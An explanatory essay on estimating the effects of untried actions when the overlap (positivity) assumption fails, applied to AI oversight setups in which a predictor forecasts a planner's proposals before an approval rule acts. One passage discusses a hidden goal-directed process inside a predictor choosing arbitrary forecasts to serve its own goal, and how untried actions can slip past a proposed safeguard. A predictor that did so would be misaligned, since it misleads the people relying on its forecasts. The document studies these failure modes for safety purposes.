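# Predicting the Effects of Untried Actions When the Overlap Assumption Fails

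## The overlap assumption and what it guarantees

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates an action's effects from records of what happened when people took it and when they did not. One of its basic conditions is the overlap assumption, often called positivity, which requires every action under study to have a probability above zero in every circumstance the study covers. This condition matters for an emerging design for keeping AI systems in check, in which one system proposes an action, a second predicts its effects, and a person or a fixed rule uses the forecast to decide whether the action goes ahead. Sometimes nobody has ever taken the proposed action, so there is no record of its consequences and the forecast must rest on something other than data about the action itself.

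The plan generator proposes actions, the consequence predictor (or predictor) forecasts their effects, and the approval rule allows, refuses or escalates each proposal. A single large model could in principle fill all these roles. Eric Drexler's "open agency" model divides the work similarly: generative models produce many proposals, critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested current systems built on this pattern in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In their strictest setting, a language model proposes an action and a world model (a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action) forecasts the consequences. A gate then admits the action or sends it back, and the language model tries again until an action passes or it stops trying. The gate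 can be a simple threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for example, the system withholds its prediction when the predicted odds of harm from acting exceed the odds from abstaining by more than a set factor.

Suppose a water utility has years of records showing how each batch of water was treated and whether it passed a safety test. Without treatment, 10% of samples fail. With chlorine at 2.0 mg/L, the highest dose the utility has ever used, 6% fail, and with ultraviolet light alone 5% fail. The utility asks an AI planner for something better and gets three proposals: raise the chlorine dose to 3.0 mg/L, use chlorine and ultraviolet light together, or add a new compound that nobody has used anywhere. The first proposal goes beyond the range of doses in the records. The second combines two treatments that the utility has used only separately, and the third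 uses a compound for which there are no records.

### Potential outcomes and three assumptions

Statisticians define a treatment's effect by comparing potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if a unit got action a, whether or not it does. For a batch of water, Y is 1 if the sample fails the test and 0 if it passes. Each batch has a potential outcome under chlorine, one under ultraviolet light and one under no treatment, but the utility observes only one of them. The average E[Y(a)] is the failure rate the utility would have if it used action a on every batch. The effect of switching treatments is the difference between two such averages. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026) list potential outcomes as one of three major frameworks for causal questions, along with structural equation models and directed acyclic graphs.

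Y(a) is defined even if no one has taken action a, so the new compound has a Y(a) for every batch, just as chlorine does. However, we may not be able to learn its average from data. Statisticians call an average identified if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, would determine a single value. Identification usually relies on three assumptions.

Consistency means that if a batch got action a, its recorded outcome is the potential outcome Y(a). This can fail. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, describes hospitals that adopt a prenatal program but carry it out badly, so their death rates are weak evidence about the program as designed. A utility has the same problem if its log reads 2.0 mg/L while the pump delivers 1.6.

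Exchangeability, or the absence of unmeasured confounding, requires that among batches with the same X, those that got action a have the same average Y(a) as those that did not. Here X is the recorded circumstances, such as the season and the muddiness of the river. The assumption fails if operators switch on the ultraviolet lamps whenever the river smells bad but do not record the smell.

Overlap completes the set. In symbols, P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs, where A is the action taken. This probability is the propensity. (Labrecque lists a fourth requirement, that nobody has mismeasured the variables.)

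Suppose the utility chose each batch's treatment at random. Exchangeability then holds by design, and the three failure rates can be used to estimate E[Y(a)] for no treatment, chlorine at 2.0 mg/L and ultraviolet light.

### The adjustment formula and the term without a value

Most data do not come from a lottery, and analysts have to adjust for circumstances. The adjustment follows from the assumptions in three steps. First, the overall average is a weighted average over circumstances:

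E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y(a) | X = x] · P(X = x)

Under exchangeability, the units that took action a have the same average as everyone else with the same x, so one can look at them alone:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

By consistency, Y(a) for those units is simply their recorded outcome:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

The last line is the adjustment formula, which expresses a quantity nobody can observe in terms of quantities that can be estimated from the records.

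Now let the propensity be zero for some x that does occur. The conditional average for that x is a ratio,

E[Y | A = a, X = x] = E[Y · 1(A = a) | X = x] / P(A = a | X = x)

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for units that took the action and 0 for the others. The numerator and the denominator are both zero. The term is an average over nobody, and it has no value. Nor can the analyst drop it, because its weight P(X = x) is still positive. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, trace the failure to the middle step of the derivation, which relies on exchangeability and overlap jointly: it conditions on a group that may be empty.

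A second method reaches the same average by weighting:

E[Y(a)] = E[ 1(A = a) · Y / P(A = a | X) ]

Inverse propensity weighting counts each unit that took the action 1/P(a | x) times, where P(a | x) is the propensity, the probability of taking action a given covariates x. If one muddy-day batch in twenty got ultraviolet light, that batch counts twenty times, representing itself and the nineteen that got something else. Within each group, the weight cancels the propensity and leaves the adjustment formula. This requires a propensity above zero, because at zero the weight is undefined and there are no units to apply it to. When propensities are close to zero, the weights are defined but very large, which makes the estimates unstable.

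### The hospitals that never used Program A

In an invented example from Labrecque, half of the hospitals in a data set use a prenatal program, Program A. Neonatal mortality is 2.3 per 1,000 births in those hospitals and 2.6 in the other half, so the program appears to reduce mortality by 0.3 per 1,000. But tertiary hospitals, which are specialized referral centers, tend to have better outcomes and are also more likely to adopt the program. Splitting the data by hospital type gives the following rates.

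| Type of hospital | Deaths per 1,000 without Program A | Deaths per 1,000 with Program A |
|---|---|---|
| Tertiary | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Non-tertiary | 2.9 | no such hospitals |

The program makes no difference among tertiary hospitals, so the apparent benefit of 0.3 came entirely from confounding. No non-tertiary hospitals used the program, so we can't compare their outcomes with and without it.

The adjustment formula shows exactly which number is missing. If all the hospitals are the same size, the averages imply that three quarters of them are tertiary, made up of every user of the program and half of the non-users, since 2.6 is midway between 2.3 and 2.9. Without the program, mortality across all hospitals would be 0.75 × 2.3 + 0.25 × 2.9 = 2.45 per 1,000. With the program, it would be 0.75 × 2.3 plus 0.25 times the mortality of non-tertiary hospitals using the program, which is not in the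 data because every user is tertiary.

The output of ordinary software does not show the blank. Labrecque points out that a regression adjusting for hospital type would return an effect of zero, estimated from the tertiary hospitals alone, and an analyst could conclude that the program works nowhere. That conclusion is right only if the program also has no effect in non-tertiary hospitals, and the table contains no evidence about whether that is true.

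### When more data help

That cell could be empty for two reasons. If only tertiary hospitals have the infrastructure to run Program A, the violation of overlap is structural, meaning the action cannot occur in the group. If the data set contained very few non-tertiary hospitals and none happened to use the program, the violation is practical. In medicine, according to *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2021), gaps in overlap can arise from contraindications (doctors do not give penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy) or from small samples.

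More data can fix only the practical kind of violation. Zivich and colleagues present a table in which all 15 people in one group were treated, and they imagine two populations that could have produced it. In one, people of this type cannot go untreated, while in the other, each has a 1% chance of going untreated. With that 1% chance, the untreated cell would be empty about 86% of the time in a group of 15, but only about 5% of the time in a group of 300. If nobody can go untreated, the cell would be empty even with three million people. Only background knowledge can show which population the table came from.

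The timing of a study can also cause a structural violation of overlap. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* (Gasparollo and Stensrud, 2026) examines medical studies that patients join on different dates and that end on a fixed date. A patient who joins one year before the end cannot be followed for two years, so enrolling more such patients would not provide any two-year outcomes.

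Even without a structural barrier, a large sample may not provide overlap. Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, followed 38,477 New Zealanders who did not attend religious services at the start of the study. Only 2 to 3% of non-attenders started attending in any year, and almost nobody attended at both later measurements, the pattern the researchers had first planned to study. So they changed their question from what would happen if everyone attended to what would happen if each person's probability of staying away fell to a fifth.

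Overlap is even harder to achieve for doses, which can take infinitely many values. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies*, note that it is virtually impossible to observe all of these values in every combination of circumstances. Having many separate treatments creates a similar shortage. Propensities sum to one, so with 1,000 treatments the average propensity is 0.001. *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments* (2026) treats such near-violations of overlap as unavoidable when the number of discrete treatments keeps growing with the sample. The effects are still identified in that setting because no propensity is exactly zero, but each treatment has few records.

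### Missing overlap, confounding and the untried action

The hospital example contains both confounding and missing overlap, which are easy to confuse. Confounding means that records of the action exist but are misleading, as the 0.3 was, while missing overlap means that there are no such records. The standard remedy for confounding is to adjust for more circumstances, but each one splits the data into finer groups, and *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) warns that the added covariates may make overlap less likely to hold. A randomized trial removes confounding and creates overlap, but only for the treatments it includes.

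Analysts can check overlap, unlike the other two assumptions. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, call it testable because one can look for circumstances in which no unit took the action. Researchers often skip this check; of the 79 intensive-care studies in the scoping review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, 54 never mentioned positivity and 20 reported a check.

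The water utility can see immediately that overlap fails for the planner's three proposals, because none of them has been tried. Its lottery removed confounding by design, but it can't supply data on those actions. An untried action is the extreme case of missing overlap, in which the propensity is zero for everyone. In the hospital example, the terms carrying three quarters of the formula's weight were still defined. For chlorine at 3.0 mg/L, no term is defined, because each is an average over nobody. The other assumptions don't help, because consistency concerns the units that took the action and exchangeability compares those units with the rest, and here there are no such units. Gasparollo and Stensrud call exchangeability "ill-posed" when the group it refers to lies outside the support, meaning the set of actions and circumstances that the data cover.

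The utility could dose at 3.0 mg/L tomorrow, but another ten years of records under present practice would not contain that dose, so the violation is effectively structural for this source of data. Only a change of practice, such as a trial, would add data at that dose.

The usual repairs fail too. In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) describe them as trading the original question for one that the analyst can answer from the data. One repair is to restrict the analysis to groups with overlap, but here there are none. Zivich and colleagues note that the alternative quantities also require at least one such group. Without one, the data identify only the average outcome under existing practice. Bao and Schomaker replace an unsupported dose with the nearest supported one. For the utility, that would mean using 2.0 mg/L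 for every batch. The resulting estimate of 6% would be sound for that dose, but the planner proposed a different one.

A trained predictor will still return an estimate for a cell with no data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems, warns of a related problem. The predictor's conditional probabilities become undefined when a scenario's probability is effectively zero, so the paper suggests rejecting questions whose premise is that improbable. An untried action can get past this safeguard because it relies on the predictor's own estimate that the scenario will occur. Once a planner has proposed the new compound, that estimate may be well above zero, even though the propensity in the records is still zero. The predictor will then return a failure rate for the compound, much as the regression returned a zero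 that covered hospitals it had no data on. The utility's records can't confirm or correct that failure rate, because they are compatible with any failure rate for the compound.

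## Why existing records cannot settle the effect of an untried action

Two worlds could fit the utility's records equally well. In both, batches treated with chlorine, with ultraviolet light or not at all fail the test at the recorded rates. The worlds differ only in the probability that the new compound, if used, would do harm, meaning that the treated batch would fail the test. That probability is 0.01 in World A and 0.9 in World B. The utility should accept the compound in World A and refuse it in World B, so it needs to know which world it is in.

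### Two worlds with the same records

Each record lists a batch's circumstances x, the action a and the outcome y. If the batches are independent, the probability of a whole data set is a product with one term per batch:

P(data | world) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ) · P(aᵢ | xᵢ) · P(yᵢ | aᵢ, xᵢ, world)

Only the last factor depends on the world, and it differs between A and B only when aᵢ is the compound. No batch ever got the compound, so every factor is the same in both worlds. Any data set the utility could collect under present practice is exactly as likely in World A as in World B. Under Bayes' rule, data change the odds between the two as follows:

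P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] · [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The last ratio is 1 regardless of the number of records, so the posterior odds (after the data) equal the prior odds (before the data).

Trying the compound would change this. One treated batch that passes the test would multiply the odds of World A by 0.99/0.1, or 9.9, and one that fails would multiply the odds of World B by 90. Ten passes in a row would multiply the odds of World A by about nine billion.

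Without such a trial, the forecast depends on the predictor's starting odds for the two worlds. Even odds give a 0.455 probability of harm, while odds of 99 to 1 in favor of World A give 0.019. An approval rule with a 5% limit would reject the compound on the first forecast and allow it on the second, even though both forecasts use the same records correctly.

Bayesian statisticians have a general form of this result. A model's unknowns can be split into those that affect the probability of the data and those that do not. Given the values of the first group, the data add nothing to prior knowledge of the second, according to *The Bayesian Way* (2025). The posterior is still a proper probability distribution as long as the prior for the second group and the posterior for the first are both proper. A Bayesian predictor will therefore return an ordinary-looking probability for the compound.

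Records of other treatments can still change that probability if the prior links them to the compound. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) calls this indirect learning. Suppose the predictor starts with a 70% belief that the compound fails exactly as often as chlorine, whatever chlorine's rate turns out to be. Chlorine records then affect the forecast for the compound because they help estimate the rate the two might share. But they don't change the 70%, because chlorine's failure rate doesn't depend on whether the compound matches it.

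### A proof that more data will not help

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the two-worlds argument in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Proposition 33). They study mixture-of-experts models, neural networks in which a router sends each input to one of several modules called experts. Here the action is the router's choice of expert, and the circumstances are the input and the state of the computation.

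The proposition states that if an action has zero probability in some circumstances that do occur, and the class of models allows at least two different effects there, the data cannot identify the action's effect in those circumstances unless structural restrictions link it to effects that the data do support. The proof constructs two sets of effects that agree wherever the action has positive probability and differ where it has none. Both produce the same observed data, so the data cannot show which is correct. An untried action has zero probability in all circumstances, so the proposition applies to all of them.

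The result depends on the class of models considered. An analyst who rules out every effect but one in advance will get a single answer, but that answer comes from this assumption. The result also does not apply to any quantity that is the same in both worlds, such as the price of the compound.

More samples from the same source don't help to estimate the effect of an untried action, and the paper describes two alternatives. The first is to make a structural assumption that connects the new action to recorded ones, such as smoothness, known component effects or a shared mechanism. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses an assumed causal graph in this way to separate the effects of surgery from those of anesthesia. The second alternative is to intervene, so that the action has a positive probability of being taken.

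Records provide little information about an action that was rarely taken. In a companion result, Wang, Gong and colleagues consider N records in which an action has propensity β, so that Nβ is the expected number of times it was taken. They show that once Nβ exceeds one, for any method of estimation there are cases in which the average error is at least a constant times 1/√(Nβ). If the utility used the compound on one batch in 100,000, a million records would contain about ten uses and would be roughly as informative about the compound as ten records.

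Even a correct causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, does not make up for the missing trials. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, prove that such a graph, even with every variable observed, does not identify an action's effect on an outcome downstream of it unless the assumptions guarantee the action a positive probability. The graph shows that the treatment affects the test result and that the season affects both, but not how much the compound changes the result.

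Automated tools can wrongly indicate that existing records settle the effect of an untried action. Several algorithms build on the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning a question about an intervention into a formula that uses only observed data. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) notes that these algorithms usually assume strict positivity, under which every combination of values of the observed variables has a probability above zero. An untried action violates this assumption because it has probability zero in the records. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) gives an example in which such an algorithm would report that the data identify an effect when they do not. The formula it returns contains a probability conditional on an event that never happens.

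### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

The same gap appears when a predictor answers questions by conditioning, which means restricting attention to the cases in which the action occurs. If the compound has probability zero, P(harm | compound) is 0/0, like the empty term in the adjustment formula. Training cannot supply the missing value. A predictor's expected training loss is an average over actions, weighted by how often each one occurs:

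expected loss = Σₐ P(a) · (average loss of the predictions for action a)

The compound's term has weight zero, so the predictor's total loss would be the same whether it forecast a 0.01 probability of harm, 0.9 or anything between.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, treats this freedom as a danger in itself. Its proposed predictor, the "Scientist AI", explains data and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals. The paper argues that this predictor would be safe partly because each question should have exactly one correct answer, which the predictor gets closer to with more computing power. But a question whose premise has probability zero has no single correct answer. The paper compares this to logic, where any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

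Training is supposed to penalize a predictor for deviating from the correct probability. The concern is that where every answer scores equally well, a hidden goal-directed process inside the network could pick whichever one served its goal. Its choice would affect the world, because people act on forecasts. In the utility's case, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.9 give the same training loss, but the choice between them determines whether the compound enters the water.

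One of the paper's safeguards can have the same problem. To stop forecasts from influencing the events they describe, the paper suggests asking hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone deleted the predictor's answer before anyone read it. If the hypothetical conflicts with the training data, it has probability zero, and any answer is again acceptable.

The argument about hidden processes is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment in which a predictor exploited the freedom. But an arbitrary forecast can do damage even without a hidden purpose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If the agent knows that it will not take the $10, the expected value of taking it is 0/0, which is undefined. In a version where the agent searches for proofs about its own behavior,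 it can prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. It therefore takes the $5, which makes the proven statement true because a conditional with a false premise is always true.

That agent's trouble comes from knowing its own choices in advance, which the utility's planner may not know. But the effect on feedback is the same. If the predictor gives the compound a 0.9 chance of harm, the utility will refuse it, and no record will ever show that the true figure was 0.01. If the predictor underestimates the harm, the utility will find out only after batches have failed.

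Economists face the same problem in decision markets, where an organizer pays experts for forecasts and then chooses an action. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that nobody can properly score a forecast about an action the organizer did not take. The standard way to keep forecasters honest is to choose partly at random, giving every action some chance, so the organizer must sometimes take an action that the forecasts rate as inferior. This would be expensive if the action were using a compound that may spoil nine batches in ten.

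A predictor can avoid 0/0 by never assigning a probability of exactly zero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the newer and more formal account of the Scientist AI, shows that the correct answer is unique whenever the prior gives a positive probability to the question's premise together with the data. A broad prior can meet this condition for the compound even though the utility has never used it. Training then has a single correct answer to aim at, which addresses the worry about hidden choices. In the two-worlds case, however, that answer depends on the prior, and is 0.455 under one prior and 0.019 under another. The paper acknowledges this limit. Its guarantees are relative to what a Bayesian would conclude from the data, and whether the data suffice to recognize the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

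### Setting an action instead of conditioning on it

A small positive probability also introduces a new error, because conditioning on a rare action means conditioning on whatever usually leads to it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that would take the best available action only if cosmic rays had disrupted its circuits. Given that it takes that action, the agent is probably broken, so the action looks bad. Similarly, if the compound could reach the water only through a mix-up during a flood, the probability of failure given the compound would reflect the flood's effects on the water as well as the compound's.

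The standard reply is that a predictor should estimate what happens if someone sets the action, regardless of why people usually take it. Causal theorists write this as P(harm | do(compound)). *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, to show how setting an action differs from observing it. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it, so every opened box in the expert's records contains a prize, and P(prize | open box 1) = 1. A system that learned from these records and opened box 1 without knowing where the prize was would assign probability 1 to finding it, although the real chance is one half.

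Setting the action gives the right answer because it leaves the location of the prize alone. Each location keeps its probability of one half:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ · P(prize | prize in 1, open 1) + ½ · P(prize | prize in 2, open 1) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0

The calculation never divides by the probability of opening box 1, so it would work even if nobody ever opened that box. Chen and Darwiche describe a causal model in general as having a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. To set an action, one deletes the arrows that point into it, fixes its value and leaves the other tables unchanged. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers have long worked this way, treating an action as a label that selects a probability distribution and assigning no probability to the action itself.

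The reply is therefore right that a causal model can define the effect of an untried action, provided that the model's mechanisms cover that action. We still need to know where the numbers in the tables come from.

In the box example, the records do not support the last term in the sum, which is the chance of finding a prize in box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The expert never opens the wrong box, so this case has a propensity of zero and never appears in the records. The value 0 comes from the description of the game. If the value were q, the answer would be ½ + ½q, so the expert's records alone are consistent with any answer from 0.5 to 1. The direction of the arrows is also an assumption. If opening a box determined where the prize was, setting the action would make the prize certain.

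The utility is in the same position. A model with table entries for no treatment, chlorine and ultraviolet light has no entry for the compound, so do(compound) is undefined until someone adds one. They could write 0.01 or 0.9. Worlds A and B are two causal models with the same graph but different numbers in that entry, and the records fit both. A model that computes the failure rate from the dose does cover chlorine at 3.0 mg/L, but its forecast depends on the assumption that the same equation holds above 2.0 mg/L.

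*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* explicitly makes a very general structural assumption of this type. Its design treats the release of a forecast as an action that someone sets, and it requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. Few would dispute the underlying idea that the laws of nature do not change. The hard part for the new compound is knowing which past events to match it with. The assumption allows both that the compound behaves like a familiar disinfectant, in which case the forecast should be reassuring, and that it reacts with something in the pipes to form a known poison, in which case the forecast should be alarming.

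### Why a language model still answers

A language model asked about the compound will usually give a fluent reply. The model assigns a probability above zero to every possible next word (or piece of a word). A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so it is also above zero. The ratio that defines the probability of a reply given a question is therefore never 0/0, which would be undefined.

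*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) traces this tendency to the way language models learn. For each word in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave that word. The loss is 4.6 if p was 0.01, 13.8 if p was one in a million, and infinite if p was zero. So unless the model can tell exactly which words are impossible, it does better to leave some probability on all of them.

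The authors suggest thinking of the result as a mixture:

P_model(word) = λ · P_true(word) + (1 − λ) · Q(word)

Here P_true is the real distribution of words in that context, Q spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and λ is close to one. A 5-gram model, a simpler and older type of model, predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from its training text. Once it produces a word that never followed the previous four, the new sequence has no counts, so the model has only Q to draw on and its output turns into gibberish.

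That gibberish at least shows that the model has run out of data. Neural language models give no such sign because they generalize. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen "house" in some context and infers that "home" could appear there too. The same ability lets a model describe an unknown compound in the phrases people use for known ones. The description may be a sensible inference from chemistry or an imitation of how water reports sound, and the reader cannot tell which from the wording.

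Programs that generate text often remove the least probable words, which Hewitt and colleagues interpret as an attempt to recover the support of the true distribution. That support is the set of plausible wordings, so no filter on word probabilities would remove "With the new compound, 4% of samples will fail", which contains only common words in a common order. A language model's probabilities concern what someone would write next. The Scientist AI's designers try to let users ask about X itself by training on records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". Such a model would estimate the compound's failure rate instead of what people would write about it, but the records would still not determine that rate.

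In an experiment by Wang, Gong and colleagues, neural networks were almost always wrong about pairings of state and action that were missing from their training data. The researchers trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on modular arithmetic with 31, 97 or 251 possible states, and withheld a quarter or half of the pairings. When they forced the networks to take actions seen in training, the result was correct at least 97% of the time. On withheld pairings, it was correct less than 1% of the time in all 18 networks. With 31 states, random guessing would have been right about 3% of the time. Nine networks trained on every pairing made no mistakes on the same test, so networks of this kind could learn the task. These are small networks on an artificial task, and larger models may generalize better. But whether or not a pairing was in the training data,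 the output was one of the possible states, so its form did not show which pairings the network had never seen.

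## How to tell whether an action is new

A forecast looks the same whether or not records support it, so an approver has to check separately whether anyone has tried the action. Searching the log doesn't settle this, because the result depends on how the approver describes the action. Described in full detail, even the utility's routine treatment of 2.0 mg/L of chlorine is new, because nobody has yet added it to tomorrow morning's water. If the description is vague enough, hardly any action is new. The new compound is a disinfectant, for example, and the utility has "added a disinfectant" thousands of times.

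### Versions of a treatment

Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, illustrates the problem with the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to drinking water. "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague to have an answer. Lundberg narrows it step by step to the effect of swallowing one mouthful of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between August 31 and September 10, compared with drinking only from other pumps. In this final version, the person who swallows it also gets no rehydration treatment for any diarrhea that follows. The example comes from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who recommends adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Each added detail makes the question clearer but leaves fewer people in the records who did exactly what the question describes.

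The utility faces the same trade-off. Suppose its log marks 8,000 batches "disinfectant added". Half got chlorine at 0.5 mg/L, and 9% of those failed the test. The other half got 2.0 mg/L, and 6% failed. The overall failure rate is 7.5%, which matches neither dose. If operators used the higher dose for 90% of batches next year, the overall rate would be 6.3%, even though the log would still list the action as "disinfectant added".

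Consistency fails when "add a disinfectant" covers different treatments, because a batch then has no single potential outcome under that label. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes the result as a comparison of different treatments under the same label. Lundberg warns that a treatment may seem to work differently across groups because the groups received different versions of it. For example, chlorine could appear to work better in summer only because operators use more of it then.

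One remedy is to count every version as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, note that this restores consistency but may leave few records for each version. If the utility distinguished five doses, four suppliers, ten pumps and 365 days of the year, it would have 73,000 versions, and 10,000 batches would provide about one record for every seven versions. *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments* shows that with k unrelated treatments and n records, the error is in general at least on the order of k/n unless the analyst assumes further structure. Here k/n is above 7, which is larger than any possible error in a failure rate, since the rate must lie between 0 and 1.

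The usual compromise is to ignore details that make no difference. VanderWeele and Hernán call this condition treatment variation irrelevance:

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every unit and all versions k and k′ of treatment a

An action is then a repeat if it differs from a recorded one only in irrelevant ways. In *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) give the example of jogging around a park, where scientists agree that the direction doesn't affect health. Which differences are irrelevant depends on the outcome. The chlorine's supplier might have no effect on the safety test but change how the water tastes.

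The utility can compare two suppliers it has already used. But to treat the new compound as a version of chlorine, it would have to assume that Y(compound) = Y(chlorine), which is a claim about the compound's effect. Worlds A and B fit the records equally well, and the claim is true in at most one of them. Deciding whether an action is new is therefore partly a causal judgment, and for an untried action that judgment has to come from outside the records.

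Sometimes the average over versions is the right quantity. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss patients who must decide whether to have an operation but cannot choose the surgeon, so they need the average over surgeons. But a planner that proposes the compound has chosen the version, and the compound contributed nothing to the 7.5%.

Some proposals specify a result but not how to achieve it. Hernán and Robins imagine a man who would have a fatal heart attack if he gained 20 kilograms by exercising less, but not if he gained it by eating more. "Gain 20 kilograms" therefore has no single outcome for him. A proposal to keep 1 mg/L of disinfectant in the pipes has the same flaw, since the utility could use chlorine, for which it has records, or the compound. An approver should ask how the result will be achieved before looking for precedents.

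Lundberg also presents the opposing view of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that a correct causal graph leaves no hidden versions and that any vagueness means the graph is missing something. This view does not make the approver's task easier, because someone still has to decide which details belong in the graph.

### Why rich descriptions leave little overlap

Describing the circumstances in more detail similarly requires more data. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) gives the example of a social benefits program. Seven coarse characteristics, such as income in three groups and age in five, produce 4,320 combinations. Observing each combination both with and without the benefit would take at least 8,640 people.

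More data would fill some of those cells, but *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) identifies a problem that does not depend on sample size. The more an analyst knows about each case, the easier it is to predict which treatment it got, and a fully predictable treatment has a propensity of zero or one. The paper studies strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators need this stronger condition for their guarantees.

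Their main result limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. Suppose half the units get the treatment, and let μ₁ₖ and μ₀ₖ be the averages of covariate k in the treated and untreated groups. With p covariates, strict overlap implies

(1/p) · Σₖ |μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ| ≤ √(B · V / p), where B = 1/[η(1 − η)] − 4

V measures how strongly the covariates vary together. Each group's covariance matrix has a largest eigenvalue, and V is the smaller of the two. If the covariates are independent and each has a variance of one, V is 1. In that case, with η = 0.1, B is about 7.1, so the average difference between the groups can be at most 2.7/√p standard deviations. That is 0.27 with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000.

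Operators who choose treatments by looking at the river will probably create larger differences than that. If they do, some batches must have propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. The bound is much looser when a few underlying factors, such as rainfall, drive most of the covariates, because V then grows with p.

D'Amour and colleagues also derive a consequence that is easier to check. If all propensities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, no classifier can correctly predict the treatment from the circumstances more than 90% of the time. If the best possible classifier does better, the analyst can drop cases with propensities below η or above 1 − η, but at most (1 − accuracy)/η of the cases will remain. At 99% accuracy and η = 0.1, the analyst would have to drop at least 90% of the batches.

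A better response is to leave out details that do not matter. Hernán and Robins note that analysts need overlap only for the variables they must adjust for, so a study of heart transplants does not need treated and untreated patients of every eye color. Knowing which variables matter is difficult, especially when the circumstances are described in text. According to *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), analysts who do not know which parts of a text matter often adjust for all of it. Groups that overlap well on the true confounders can then appear to overlap poorly because of redundant or irrelevant words. The effect is still identified, but the weights become unstable. A predictor that reads the utility's whole operating log could likewise treat a routine case as unprecedented because of a remark about a broken coffee machine. However, cutting the text may remove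 a confounder.

Describing the circumstances more simply helps with rare actions but not with the compound, whose propensity is zero however we describe the batches. The compound would have records only if we described the action more broadly, and those would be records of chlorine.

### What counts as a record

The utility's log contains test results. A language model's training data are text, and text can mention the compound for many reasons.

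| What the predictor has | Example for the compound | What its content depends on | Does it support a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome | A log entry giving a treated batch's test result | What happened to that batch | Yes, for the same version in similar circumstances |
| Report of an outcome | A press release about another town's trial | What happened, and what the writer noticed and chose to publish | Partly, depending on how reliable and selective the reporting is |
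| Theoretical prediction | A chemist's calculation that the compound kills bacteria | The theory and the tests of other chemicals behind it | Indirectly, through those other tests |
| Fiction or speculation | A novel in which the compound poisons a town | What the writer imagined | No |
| Nothing | No mention anywhere | | No |

Data link an action to its consequences only if they include observed outcomes of that action or reports of them. A compound could be the subject of a thousand articles and still be untried, because the articles might not report any outcomes of using it.

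A text is evidence about an effect only to the extent that its content would probably have been different if the effect were different. A passed test favors World A because a pass is likelier there (0.99, against 0.1 in World B). A scene in a novel is equally likely in both worlds, so it leaves the odds where they were. (A novelist may know some chemistry, in which case the scene is an unreliable version of a theoretical prediction.)

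A report of a test result can be evidence, but it is weaker than seeing the result directly. Suppose a manufacturer tests one batch and announces a pass whenever the batch passes and half the time when it fails. The chance of such an announcement is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 in World A and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in World B. Reading it multiplies the odds of World A by 1.8, compared with 9.9 for seeing the batch pass. If the manufacturer always announced a pass, the announcement would carry no information. If 500 websites copied the announcement, the claim would appear 500 times in the data of a model trained on those websites, but all the copies would still be based on one trial.

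Theoretical predictions are harder to classify. Worlds A and B share every record up to now, so a chemist who has never tested the compound would write the same paper in both. The paper might still be useful if it explains how the compound resembles tested chemicals, and a predictor that lacked this information should change its forecast. The new forecast would be an extrapolation from those chemicals, and an approver should treat it as one.

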